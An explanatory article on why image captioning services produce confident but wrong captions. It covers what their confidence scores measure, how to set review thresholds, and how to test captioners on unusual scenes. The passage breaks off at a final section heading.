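# Confident but wrong image captions, and when a captioning system should defer to a person

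## How captioning and tagging services describe a picture

An image captioning system writes a sentence that describes a picture, such as "a dog asleep on a sofa". Image tagging is a simpler technique that attaches single labels, or tags, such as "dog" or "outdoor". Several large technology companies sell both as online services. A customer's program sends a picture and receives a caption or tags, often with a number that looks like a measure of certainty.

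Suppose a captioning service returns "a dinosaur on a surfboard" with a confidence score of 0.87. If the picture shows a surfer in a baggy green wetsuit, the caption is wrong, but the score gives a person who cannot see the picture a reason to believe it. The picture may instead show a toy dinosaur on a surfboard, and an editor who deletes the caption because it looks silly then removes an accurate description.

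The words and the number are the same in both cases, so a reader who cannot see the picture can judge the caption by little except its plausibility. Kelly (2026), in *What's The Funniest AI Description You've Ever Gotten?*, asked other members of AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple devices, for their favourite mistakes. Siri, Apple's assistant, had described one member's photo as an elephant and a calf. He assumed it showed his Labrador and his terrier on the beach, because his wife would probably have mentioned an elephant in Somerset. His reasoning was sensible, but it would also lead him to reject the toy dinosaur, and it would not help him spot a wrong caption that sounds ordinary.

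A confidence score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, that a system returns with a tag or caption to indicate how likely the output is to be right. Scores are calibrated if they match how often the outputs are right, so that about 80% of all outputs scored 0.8 are correct. Calibration can't be judged from a single case. Microsoft's *Image descriptions*, a help page for the company's captioning service, shows the caption "a city with tall buildings" with a score of only 0.48, although the caption fits. This doesn't prove bad calibration, because a calibrated service would be right on about half of the captions it scores near 0.48. CSS-Tricks, a website for web developers, got "a hand holding a cellphone" from a Microsoft service with a score of 0.96. The worrying case is a confident error, which is a wrong output that has a high score or is worded with no sign of doubt.

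### How a tagger works

A tagger's neural network first computes features, a long list of numbers, from the picture's pixels. The network's final layer then combines the features into one raw number for every label on a fixed list. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts each raw number z to a score between 0 and 1. A raw number of 3 becomes 0.95, 0 becomes 0.5, and −3 becomes 0.05. The service returns the labels with high enough scores.

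Tran, He and colleagues (2016) described a Microsoft system of this kind in *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild*. They trained one classifier on 700 visual concepts from a standard research collection, and a second on about 1,500 objects, using pictures from commercial image search engines. Microsoft now says its tags cover thousands of objects, living things, scenes and actions.

A tagger scores each label separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. In an example from Packt's *The Computer Vision API*, one photo received "bench" and "outdoor", both with scores above 0.99. Those labels are compatible, but a tagger can also return both "dinosaur" and "person" for the same green shape, because a high score for one does not lower the score for the other.

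The fixed list also limits what a tagger can get right. If the list has "dinosaur" but not "toy", a picture of a toy dinosaur can be tagged "dinosaur" but never "toy". Tags also have no grammar to show how objects relate, so "dinosaur", "surfboard" and "sea" could describe a dinosaur on the board, under it, or printed on it.

### How a captioner works

A captioner has to produce those relations, and it usually writes the caption one word at a time. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014) describes an early and influential version of this method. A network first trained to classify images turns the picture into features. A second network takes in these features and keeps a running memory of the sentence so far. For every word in its dictionary, it computes the probability that the word comes next, and here the probabilities do add up to 1. The program picks a word, feeds it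 back into the second network, and repeats until it picks a special stop marker.

The probability of a whole caption is the product of the steps:

P(caption | picture) = P(word 1 | picture) × P(word 2 | picture, word 1) × … × P(stop | picture, all words)

Vinyals and colleagues trained the networks to give the highest possible probability to the captions people had written for the training pictures. Training therefore aims for captions that resemble human ones, and no step checks the finished sentence against the picture.

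A worked example with invented probabilities shows what can follow from this. The picture is the toy dinosaur on the board. After "a", the network gives "dinosaur" a probability of 0.40 and "man" 0.35, and the remaining 0.25 is split among other words.

| Step | Caption A | Probability | Product so far | Caption B | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.90 | 0.900 | a | 0.90 | 0.900 |
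| 2 | dinosaur | 0.40 | 0.360 | man | 0.35 | 0.315 |
| 3 | on | 0.60 | 0.216 | riding | 0.70 | 0.221 |
| 4 | a | 0.90 | 0.194 | a | 0.95 | 0.209 |
| 5 | surfboard | 0.80 | 0.156 | surfboard | 0.90 | 0.189 |
| 6 | (stop) | 0.95 | 0.148 | (stop) | 0.95 | 0.179 |

Greedy search, which takes the most likely word at every step, writes the correct caption, "a dinosaur on a surfboard". Beam search keeps several unfinished sentences and compares the products of their word probabilities. With only two kept, it ends on "a man riding a surfboard", because that caption's product is 0.179 and the dinosaur caption's is 0.148. Sampling draws each word at random according to its probability, so it starts with "a dinosaur" on some requests and "a man" on others.

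Beam search selects the wrong caption because its later words are so predictable. Many training captions describe men riding surfboards, so once the model has written "man", the rest of the caption is highly probable. The model's tendency to write what is usual in its training text, whatever the picture shows, is called the language prior. It does the most harm on an unusual scene, a picture whose objects, combinations of objects or style are rare in the training data.

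Beam search is still a reasonable choice in general. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 candidate sentences, and greedy search scored about two points lower on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with human captions. But 0.148 and 0.179 are each the probability of one exact wording, not the probability that the caption is true. "A toy dinosaur on a surfboard" would be at least as true but have a different probability.

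An early demonstration from the University of Toronto shows tags and captions for what is evidently a surfing photo. The tags were "waves", "swells", "wave", "porpoise" and "tidal", none of which refers to a surfer. All five generated captions mentioned a person. In four of them the person was on a surfboard, and one of those four also included the phrase "on a cliff".

### From a sentence with a score to a paragraph without one

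The older dedicated services combined these parts into a pipeline. In the system that Tran and colleagues built, a language model used the tagger's concepts to write a set of candidate captions. Another model ranked the candidates, mainly by how closely each matched the picture. A separate small model, trained on about 2,500 captions that people had graded for quality, then computed the confidence score for the top-ranked caption. When the score fell below 0.25, the system replaced the caption with a vaguer one, such as "this image is about" followed by the top concept. On 1,380 Instagram pictures, this fallback raised the share of captions that judges rated good or excellent from 31.5% to 47.9%.

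Captioning services gave customers a short sentence and a confidence score. CaptionBot, a public captioning demonstration from Microsoft, expressed the score in words. *Not Really Confident*, one user's record of 267 CaptionBot captions, many of them for paintings, contains 67 that began "I think it's" and 200 that began "I am not really confident, but I think it's". One of the 67 more confident captions described a painting as "a pizza sitting on top of a tree", which may have been accurate.

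Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and write text, are now replacing these services. Microsoft will retire its Image Analysis service in September 2028 and lists its GPT models among the alternatives. The procedure has changed less than the output. *Harnessing Caption Detailness for Data-Efficient Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes the models' design, in which one network encodes the picture and a large language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. *Surprisal reveals diversity gaps in image captioning* (Ilinykh and Dobnik, 2025) compared five such models using greedy search and nucleus sampling, which draws at random from only the most probable tokens.

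General-purpose models write much longer captions than dedicated captioning models do. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports average lengths on one standard test set of 9 to 10 words for dedicated captioners, 10.4 for people, and between 22 and 124 for general-purpose models on their default prompts. Each added detail is another chance for object hallucination, which means naming something that is not in the picture. *CCCaption* (2026) attributes both hallucination and incomplete captions partly to training on human-written captions that reflect their writers' preferences.

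The longer reply usually comes with no score, and multiplying the probabilities of its words would not give a useful one. For a paragraph of 100 words, each with a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.00003 even if every detail is correct. The wording doesn't signal doubt either. In the AppleVis thread that Kelly started, Scott Davert reported that he photographed his living room with smart glasses and got a description of a traditional Chinese garden, with red and green roof ornaments, a twisted pine and modern towers in the background. A different app, given a similar picture of the same area, described a woman in a floral armchair and a white dog on someone's lap. Davert called the second description far more accurate. Both were fluent and specific, and the wrong one contained no more hedging than the other.

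A caption can sound certain on its own, but generating several for the same picture can reveal inconsistencies. One member did this in *Lets see your best AI Image Caption!*, a thread on a web forum that had just added automatic captions. One caption described teenagers hopping over a white car, and another described five young people jumping off the bumper of an old car.

### Who uses the output, and what an error costs

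Whether a caption is good enough depends on what it is for. In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues distinguish captions that replace a picture, as accessibility requires, from captions that add to one, as in a newspaper. Readers can correct a wrong caption only if they also have the picture.

Blind people are mostly in the second position. They rely on alt text, the written description of an image that a screen reader speaks aloud, and on apps that describe what the phone's camera is pointing at. *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment* (2023) gives two examples of mistakes that could harm them. Two captioning models both described a bottle of dishwasher liquid as a drink, one of them as green tea, in a photo the study had classed as easy. That mistake could poison someone. One of the models also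 misread a banknote as a twenty, with high confidence, which could cost the user money.

Omissions are harder to notice, because a caption that leaves out a person gives the listener no sign that anyone is missing. *ROME* (2023), a paper on ways of exposing captioning errors, found faults in Facebook's automatic alt text on 57 of 100 images, though this is not an estimate of the error rate for everyday photos. Of the faults, 37 were omissions, 11 were wrong quantities, and only 2 were misnamed objects.

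People writing a document can see their own pictures, so they can correct a wrong draft description in a few seconds if they read it. Microsoft's *Overview* of automatic alt text says that PowerPoint, Word and the Edge browser all generate it with the company's captioning service. Clemson University's *PowerPoint* guide says that PowerPoint adds a message marking the text as AI-generated. James Madison University tells its staff to treat such text as a first draft, since it may misidentify people or objects. If the writer skips the check, any errors reach blind readers, who cannot compare the text with the picture.

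Museums and archives use these services mainly to help people find things. The Harvard Art Museums' *About the AI Explorer* explains that the museums collect descriptions of their artworks from nine services, including dedicated taggers and newer language models, and match visitors' search words against those descriptions. A wrong tag brings up an irrelevant painting, which is a small nuisance. A missing tag is worse, because the work never appears and nobody notices. The museums also publish the output to draw attention to the services' differences and biases, and an absurd tag is useful evidence of these. Alt text similarly helps web search engines index a picture, and *ROME* warns that wrong text can lead them to recommend the wrong image.

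When errors have serious consequences, a captioning system needs an alternative to publishing its caption. It can abstain, by returning no caption or a message that it could not identify what is shown, or it can defer, by passing the picture to a human reviewer. An archive can let a picture wait a week for a reviewer, but a blind person holding a bottle in the kitchen may need an answer at once, so abstaining is often the only safe option there.

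Captioning systems usually publish a caption automatically only if its score meets a threshold. Suppose a system captions 1,000 pictures with a threshold of 0.6, and 700 captions score at or above it. Coverage, the share of pictures whose captions are published without review, is 70%. If 35 of those 700 captions are wrong, the selective risk, the share of unreviewed captions that are wrong, is 5%. Under this rule, the system publishes the dinosaur caption at 0.87 whether the picture shows a toy or a surfer, while the accurate city caption at 0.48 is among the 300 that wait for a person. Reviewers can still miss errors in those 300 because they are prone to automation bias, a tendency to accept the machine's output.

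## Find out what the confidence score measures

A customer can't clearly interpret a threshold of 0.6 without knowing what the score measures. Providers and researchers use "confidence" for at least four quantities: the probability of a single label, a combination of the probabilities of a caption's words, a number that a language model writes on request, and the output of a separate model trained to grade captions. These numbers can look alike in a response, but the same caption can get 0.83 by one method and 0.12 by another.

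The label score is the simplest. A tagger computes it with the sigmoid function, and Microsoft defines it as an estimate of a tag's likelihood. It applies only to that tag. Scores of 0.95 for "woman" and 0.90 for "goat" don't give the probability that the woman is feeding the goat, or even that the picture contains both, because errors on the two tags may be correlated.

### Combining the probabilities of the words

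A captioner computes a probability for every word it writes, so a developer can combine these probabilities into a score for the sentence without training anything new, but it is hard to choose how to combine them.

Take an invented caption, "a woman feeding a goat beside a wooden fence", for a photo in which the animal is a large dog. Suppose the model gave the words these probabilities, leaving out the stop marker:

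a 0.95, woman 0.90, feeding 0.80, a 0.95, **goat 0.30**, beside 0.80, a 0.95, wooden 0.85, fence 0.95

The table compares the full caption with a version that stops after "goat".

| Method | "a woman feeding a goat" | "a woman feeding a goat beside a wooden fence" |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the probabilities | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ordinary average | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Geometric average | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Lowest single probability | 0.30 | 0.30 |

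The four extra words are correct, and the model gave each a probability of at least 0.80, yet they cut the product by almost 40%. Because no probability exceeds 1, adding words can never raise the product. A threshold on the product therefore favours short captions, which in alt text often leave something out.

Averaging removes the penalty for length. The geometric average is the nth root of the product, where n is the number of words. Software usually computes it from logarithms:

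geometric average = exp[(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

By either average, the longer caption now scores higher than the shorter one, although both call the dog a goat. Easy words such as "a" and "fence" dilute the effect of "goat", the word that matters. A nine-word caption in which every word had a probability of 0.79 would get the same geometric average, even though it contained no low-probability words. The dilution gets worse in the long replies of vision-language models. If 99 words have a probability of 0.95 and one wrong noun has 0.30, the ordinary average is 0.944, compared with 0.950 if the noun also had a probability of 0.95.

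Models also assign probabilities to tokens, which can be parts of words. If a model splits "wetsuit" into "wet" and "suit", the second token is nearly certain once the first is there, and it raises the average a little more.

The lowest probability picks out "goat". *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness* (2024) draws the same contrast between one score for a whole sentence and a score for each token. But a low word probability isn't always a sign of error. A model may give "sofa" and "couch" about 0.5 each when both are right. A high probability for a wrong word is more dangerous. If most training captions about a woman holding out food by a fence mention a goat, the language prior may raise "goat" to 0.90 for this photo too. The score in every row of the table then goes up, and the caption becomes a confident error.

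### Asking a model for a number

A vision-language model will write a score if prompted for one. *RubiCap* (2026), a paper on training models to write detailed captions, prompts a model to grade five captions of the same picture. The model gives each caption whole-number scores from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and hallucination, with two or three sentences of visual evidence, and then ranks the five. A 10 is the best score for accuracy but the worst for hallucination. A plausible claim that nobody could verify from the picture counts as mild hallucination and scores 2 to 4.

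Such a prompt at least defines what the number is supposed to mean, which some commercial services don't do. But the model produces the "8" in an accuracy score the same way it produces "goat", by predicting the next token. No formula connects the 8 to the probabilities of the caption's words, or to how often captions with that score are right. An 8 out of 10 therefore doesn't mean the caption has an 80% probability of being correct, and a change to the prompt can shift all the scores at once. If the same model wrote the caption, it may also repeat its mistake when it grades the caption.

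### A separate confidence model, and how CaptionBot put it into words

The remaining method is to train a second model on captions that people have graded. The system Tran and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2016 is a useful historical example because they listed everything that went into its score.

Their captioner already contained a network that turned the picture into 1,000 numbers and the caption into another 1,000 so as to compare them. The confidence model took in all 2,000, plus five more:

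- how closely the picture and caption matched
- how probable the language model found the wording
- the same figure adjusted for length
- the length itself
- the logarithm of the number of detected tags that the caption mentioned

The model was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and puts the sum through the sigmoid function:

score = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀₀₅x₂₀₀₅))

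The weights came from 2,450 captioned pictures: 750 from COCO, the research collection used to train the captioner, 750 from an MIT and Adobe photography collection, and 950 from Instagram. That is barely more examples than weights, so the model could easily have picked up quirks of those pictures, which is a reason to be wary of its scores on other kinds of pictures.

People had graded the captions as excellent, good, bad or embarrassing. In the paper's test instructions, a good caption had no errors but could omit important details, while a bad one might contain an error or just miss the gist. The score therefore estimates whether people would find a caption acceptable, which is not quite the same as whether it is true.

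Tran and colleagues didn't report how they reduced four grades to the yes-or-no target that logistic regression normally needs, but their results suggest that they counted excellent and good as yes. On the Instagram test pictures, the average score was 0.59 for excellent captions, 0.51 for good, 0.26 for bad and 0.20 for embarrassing. Weighted by how common each grade was, the overall average is about 0.35, close to the 31.5% of captions that judges rated excellent or good. A close match on average doesn't establish that the scores are calibrated at every level.

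The scores also varied a lot within each grade, with standard deviations of around 0.2. A caption that scored 0.40 was less than one standard deviation from the averages for excellent, good and bad captions. Many bad captions would have passed the system's cut-off of 0.25, since their average score was just above it.

Even so, the score was useful where the captioner was weak. Replacing low-scoring captions with vaguer ones raised the share rated excellent or good only from 73.4% to 75.2% on COCO, but from 44.9% to 55.7% on the MIT and Adobe photographs. The gain on Instagram was even larger. The confidence model was trained on all three kinds of picture, so these results don't show how it would have done on others, such as museum paintings.

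CaptionBot turned the service's scores into phrases. Its typical openings were "I'm not really sure but I think it's" and "I'm 98% sure that's", according to MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2016) in *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*. The captions in *Not Really Confident* have only two openings, neither with a percentage, so the wording evidently varied. Using two phrases reduces the scores to high or low. A percentage keeps the detail but may lead listeners to treat the score as a calibrated probability.

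In one of the tweets that MacLeod and colleagues used, a photo of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage had a caption about a man doing a skateboard trick at night, rightly introduced by the words "I am not really confident". Another caption, for an altered photo of two copies of Michelangelo's David, described a person holding a tennis racquet and added "she seems neutral face". One of the more confident captions in *Not Really Confident* described a graffiti-covered wall and then attributed an expression to "he". The remarks about faces look like the output of a separate detector. Tran and colleagues' confidence model took no input about facial expressions, so if CaptionBot used that model, its opening phrase applied to a part of the sentence that the score did not measure.

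The practice of describing confidence in a caption with words outlived CaptionBot. Microsoft's *Everything you need to know to write effective alt text* tells authors to remove comments such as "Description generated with high confidence" from automatic alt text. An author who leaves the comment in gives readers a claim about certainty with no number or definition. MacLeod and colleagues found that stressing the chance of error made blind readers more likely to doubt the caption, so the wording matters as well as the score.

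### Reading a response from Azure

Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, and its Image Analysis service returns a caption as a piece of text with a number attached. Microsoft's *Image captions (version 4.0)* gives this example:

```
"captions": [
  {
    "text": "a man pointing at a screen",
    "confidence": 0.4891590476036072
  }
]
```

The sixteen decimal places come from the way computers store numbers and don't indicate precision. A score of 0.49 doesn't mean "slightly more likely wrong than right" unless the scores are calibrated. In its general guidance on the service, Microsoft defines confidence both as the likelihood of a tag and as "the accuracy of a prediction as a percentage", although accuracy is normally a property of many predictions and the service returns a fraction. Neither definition covers how the service calculates one number for a sentence.

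Customers can ask for gender-neutral captions, in which the service replaces words such as "man" with "person". Microsoft's *Quickstart*, a guide for programmers, shows one such caption, "a person pointing at a screen", with a score of 0.4892. This is the earlier score rounded to four places, so the picture is almost certainly the same. But "a person" is correct whenever "a man" is, and also when the person is a woman, so a new estimate of whether the caption was true should have been at least slightly higher. The service most likely scores the original caption, then replaces the word without updating the score.

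The response in the *Quickstart* also includes the text in the photo, with a separate "confidence" for each word. The words "Daily SCRUM", a common name for a team meeting, get 0.18 and 0.11. "Churlette", which looks like a misreading of "Charlotte", gets 0.46. A program that applied a threshold of 0.4 to every field called "confidence" would accept the caption and "Churlette" but reject "Daily SCRUM", which was read correctly.

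### A threshold of 0.4, and one of 0.0

In July 2025, Microsoft recommended a confidence threshold for alt text of 0.4 for version 3.2 of the service and 0.0 for version 4.0. It noted that the right threshold depends on the pictures and how the captions are used.

No score can fall below 0, so a threshold of 0.0 never sends a caption to a reviewer, even if the customer believes a confidence check is in place. Coverage is 100%, and the selective risk equals the service's error rate on the customer's pictures.

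Microsoft gave no reason for the difference. It may have judged the newer captions good enough to publish whatever their score, which would mean errors are rare. The newer scores may also run lower for captions of the same quality. Or they may be worse at separating right captions from wrong ones, which would make them of little use. Only a test on the customer's own pictures can show which explanation is right.

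In any of these cases, a customer can't carry a threshold from one version to the other. Microsoft describes the captioning model in version 4.0 as more advanced and able to handle a wider range of pictures, and a new model can produce a different distribution of scores. If a customer had found that captions above 0.5 were reliable in version 3.2, the same setting after an upgrade would send "a man pointing at a screen" to a reviewer, and the customer's experience with the old version wouldn't show whether that caption needed review.

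The advice has also changed in at least one place. By July 2026, the page's edition for Azure in China, which Microsoft publishes separately, still gave 0.4 for version 3.2 but no longer gave a figure for version 4.0. Anyone who finds 0.0 in an old configuration file should check the current page for their region before relying on that value.

Microsoft's general guidance is a better starting point than either figure. Microsoft recommends collecting pictures that people have labelled, comparing the service's output with those labels, and adjusting the threshold until the balance of errors is acceptable. Captions that score below the threshold should then go for further review, so a threshold of 0.0 would send none.

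### What other services return

A customer who moves to a newer product may lose the confidence score. Microsoft proposes Content Understanding as one replacement for Image Analysis. This service uses a large language model to fill in fields, such as a description, and to assign confidence scores to some of them. But in its November 2025 release notes, Microsoft limited those scores to documents. A customer who moved picture captions to that release would have had no score to compare with a threshold.

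Google Cloud Vision, an image analysis service, has separate lists for labels, landmarks, logos and located objects, with the located objects sorted by confidence score. For labels and similar results, an older version of Google's programming library had three numbers, all from 0 to 1. "Confidence" was the accuracy of the detection, for example whether the picture contains a tower. "Topicality" was the relevance of the label, so it would be higher for "tower" in a photo of the Eiffel Tower than in one of a distant tall building, even if both were equally certain to contain a tower. Google described "score" only as an "overall score of the result".

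Google's *Class EntityAnnotation*, a reference page for programmers, marks "confidence" as deprecated and directs them to "score" instead, the number with the vaguest definition. A developer who treats the score as the probability that the object is there is assuming something that isn't in Google's definition.

Even the scale can differ between providers. Amazon Rekognition, an image-labelling service, reports confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100, so a threshold of 0.8 copied from another provider would accept almost every label.

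General-purpose vision-language models return text by default. Some providers also offer the logarithm of each token's probability, so the 0.30 that "goat" received above would appear as −1.20. The customer then has to choose how to combine these values, and faces the same problems with products and averages. If a provider offers only text, the customer can still request a written score or look for signs of doubt in another way, such as by comparing several captions of the same picture.

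### Questions to put to a provider

A customer should get answers to these questions in writing, for the exact model version in use:

- Does the number belong to a tag, a word or the whole caption? If the service edits the caption afterwards, does it compute the score again?
- How does the service compute it? If it combines word probabilities, does it correct for length?
- If a separate model produces the score, what pictures did that model learn from, and who graded the captions?
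- What counted as correct? A score trained on overall quality may be low for a true but incomplete caption, and one trained only on errors may be high for a caption that leaves out a person.
- Does the service drop or replace low-scoring results before the customer sees them? If it does, the customer's own test will miss part of the errors.
- Has the provider checked that the scores are calibrated, and on what kind of pictures? A good result on holiday photos says little about engravings or X-rays.
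- How much notice will customers get before the model changes, and can they run the old and new versions side by side on the same pictures?
- Which outputs come without a score, and does the planned replacement return one for images?

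## Test the service on unusual scenes

The customer still has to test the service, whatever the provider answers, and testing with ordinary pictures is slow. *HalDec-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect caption errors, needed many sentences to collect enough hallucinations because most of what the captioners wrote was correct. Fifty holiday photos might produce no errors. Unusual scenes produce errors much faster, and those errors follow patterns that a tester can plan for.

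### The nearest thing the system can name

A tagger chooses labels from a fixed list, so it gives an unlisted object either the label of something similar or no label. Captioners have a similar but looser limit, since they most readily describe things that were common in their training captions. Microsoft trained its 2016 captioner on COCO, which has 80 object classes, according to Microsoft's *Novel object captioning surpasses human performance on benchmarks*. These include giraffes, cakes, kites, surfboards, skis and toothbrushes.

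*Not Really Confident* is Ben Sisto's record of the captions that CaptionBot gave to 267 images of abstract art in April 2016. His introduction, *Looking at Abstract Art with Microsoft CaptionBot, April 17-28 2016*, explains that he worked through Wikipedia's list of abstract painters and picked an image that summed up each one's style. Few of the images, if any, can have shown a giraffe, but nine of the captions include giraffes. Other words recur too. Cakes are in 18 captions, "a colorful kite" appears six times, and a toothbrush, a pair of skis and "a person on a surf board in a skate park" appear four times each.

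*Microsoft's CaptionBot doesn't understand video games* (Hartup, 2016), published three days before Sisto started, gives captions for 13 game images. CaptionBot described Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature, as "a close up of two giraffes near a tree" and Sonic, a blue hedgehog, as a person on a surfboard in a skate park. Both captions also appear in Sisto's list, for paintings. Nearly half of that list consists of captions that occur more than once, so CaptionBot seems to have reused a small set of phrases when a picture resembled nothing in its training data.

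COCO's 80 categories don't explain everything in Sisto's captions. Graffiti appears in 29 of them but isn't one of the categories, although COCO's own captions are free sentences and can mention other things. The overlap in words also doesn't prove which pictures CaptionBot learned from.

Other services had trouble with art too. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported on a 2018 talk that compared four services on paintings from the Harvard Art Museums. Microsoft's service described György Kepes's *Random Patterns* as "a bathroom with graffiti on the wall", and a still life with a watermelon as "cake with fruit on the table". Google's tags for the still life included "citrillus", evidently a misspelling of the watermelon's Latin name, so an editor who removed the strangest result would have deleted the right one.

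These examples are dated. Microsoft later trained a captioner on pictures that had tags but no captions, which let it name objects, such as an accordion, that its training captions never mentioned. Current vision-language models have far larger vocabularies, but a collection of regional farm tools can still contain objects that were rare in their training data, and a tester should include some.

### What the surroundings suggest

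*This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (Nautilus, 2018), by the optics researcher Janelle Shane, shows pictures of green hillsides in which Microsoft's Azure service reported sheep. Shane zoomed in on one picture and found none. The service made the same mistake on every similar landscape she tried. Presumably, many of its training pictures of such hills contained sheep, so grass alone was enough for it to report them.

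Captioners also misidentify animals in unusual places. They labeled sheep indoors as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or giraffes. Most of these examples came from a different captioner, NeuralTalk2, and Shane gathered them in a Twitter thread of funny mistakes, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

The statistics behind such guesses are easy to compute. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark on hallucination, measures how often an object *o* accompanies an object *a* in COCO:

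C(a, o) = N(a, o) / N(a)

Here N(a) is the number of pictures containing *a*, and N(a, o) is the number containing both *a* and *o*. One COCO picture has labels for a backpack, a book, a mobile phone and a knife, but not for a person. For at least one of those four objects, about 90% of the COCO pictures that contain it also contain a person. The same figure for a zebra instead of a person is close to zero. A captioner that adds a person to scenes like this one will usually be right, but it will be wrong when nobody is there.

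People turn up in pictures of every kind, so this measure tends to select them whatever the scene. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) corrects for that with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, o) = log [P(a, o) / (P(a) × P(o))]

The result is zero if the two objects occur together no more often than they would by chance. For each picture, the study added up these values and chose the absent object most strongly associated with the scene. The models it tested were accurate on objects that were present and on absent objects picked at random, but less accurate on absent objects that suited the scene.

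An out-of-place object can also cause a model to miss or mislabel objects near it. *The Elephant in the Room* (2018) cut objects out of some COCO photos, pasted them into others, and ran object detectors on the results. An elephant pasted into a living room often went undetected. In some positions it stopped the detector from finding a cup or a book, and in one it changed a chair's label to "couch". Object detectors locate and label things without writing sentences, so the language prior can't be the only cause of errors on unusual scenes.

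### When the usual answer overrides the picture

Models can also give the usual answer when the unusual object is in plain view. *Breaking Common Sense* (2023) introduced WHOOPS!, a set of pictures made to test this. *Compositional Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Large Multimodal Models* (2023) describes it as 500 synthetic images that defy common sense, with captioning as one of four tasks.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used these images to study when a model's language prior overrides what the image shows. In one, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder, where most people would expect a parrot. They gave a model the picture and an unfinished statement, then compared the probabilities of the usual ending and the ending that matched the picture. They counted a picture only if the model preferred the usual ending without seeing the picture. When shown the picture, eleven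 open models preferred the matching ending in 64% to 82% of cases.

They then blurred the pictures or added noise, and fitted this formula:

ln [P / (1 − P)] = a × ln τ − b × π + c

P is the probability that the model gives the answer shown in the picture. τ is the picture's clarity, which is 1 for a clean picture and 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of width σ. π is how strongly the model prefers the usual answer when it has no picture, and a, b and c are fitted constants. For LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, a was 0.31. A blur of 4 pixels gives τ = 1/17, which lowers the left-hand side by about 0.88. For a typical picture, this reduces the chance of the right answer from 73% to roughly 53%.

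Clarity also mattered for three current commercial models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. But in the open models the two factors explained only 3% to 10% of the variation between cases, so a tester can't use them to predict which pictures will fail.

Counting gives a cleaner test, because the right answer is a number. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, giving dogs a fifth leg, birds a third, and the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five leading models of the time answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. On the altered pictures, which also included optical illusions and patterned grids, they averaged 17% accuracy and gave the usual answer 76% of the time. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38%, so the background was part of what misled the models.

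In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, on a larger set of 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures, mostly with small counts. They also showed each picture to 25 people for a few seconds. The people did almost equally well on both kinds, while the models' average accuracy fell by 42 points on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual count. Missing parts were harder for the models than extra ones. They gave the usual count for 64% to 67% of pictures with something removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with something added. Warning the models that some images were altered raised accuracy by only 4.3 points.

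Two other 2026 papers give newer figures. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared original and altered pictures in five areas, from logos to brain scans. Its prompts reminded the model of the usual fact before asking about the picture, which makes the test harsher than everyday use. *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ran 128 questions from Vo and colleagues' benchmark on models available in November 2026.

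| Test | Who answered | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vo and colleagues | five models, average | 100% | 17.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | 16 models, average | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | people | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | not reported | 50.8% |
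| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Haiku 5.5 | not reported | 62.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | not reported | 74.7% |

The rise from 17% to between 51% and 75% suggests progress, though the 128 questions may be easier or harder overall than the full benchmark. Neither GPT-6 Luna nor Claude Haiku 5.5 is its maker's strongest model, but a customer who chooses a model of this class should expect it to miss many altered details.

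All these tests had the model answer a question or complete a statement, and a captioning service does neither. It may caption an image of a five-legged dog "a dog standing on grass", which is true but omits the extra leg. The percentages therefore can't be used as caption error rates.

### Wrong relations, wrong numbers and omissions

*ROME* tests captions directly. Its program erases one or two objects from a photo, fills the gap with matching background, and has the service caption both versions. Every object named in the edited photo's caption should also appear in the original's caption, because erasing things can't add any:

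objects(edited caption) ⊆ objects(original caption)

After erasing every instance of an object from a photo, the program also checks that the caption no longer names it. Testers don't have to write correct captions first, so they can run thousands of comparisons with little effort. In one case, the original photo showed colourful vases in a stone window. After the program erased a vase, the captioner described "a group of balls". When only one vase was left, it reported two.

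The study made 9,250 pairs from 226 photos and used them to test four research captioners and Azure. Azure broke the rules on 1,895 pairs, about a fifth, and people confirmed a caption error in 1,670 of these. Across the five systems, 41% of the errors were wrong objects, 34% were omissions, 23% were wrong quantities and 2% were wrong actions or relations, such as describing a dog on a leash as "tied to a backpack".

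The 2% is probably too low, because the rules only compare the names of objects. "A man riding a horse" and "a man standing next to a horse" contain the same two object names, so the rules don't flag the difference. The rules also miss any mistake that a service makes consistently. If Azure reports sheep on an empty hillside both before and after the program erases a fence, the captions agree and the pair passes.

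The study then tested 100 of its images in PowerPoint, and 46 produced errors: 29 omissions, 13 wrong objects, three wrong quantities and one wrong action. All 100 had already caused errors in the research captioners or Azure, so the 46% shows how often errors carried over to another product in 2023, not PowerPoint's error rate on ordinary slides.

### Blurred, badly framed and blank photographs

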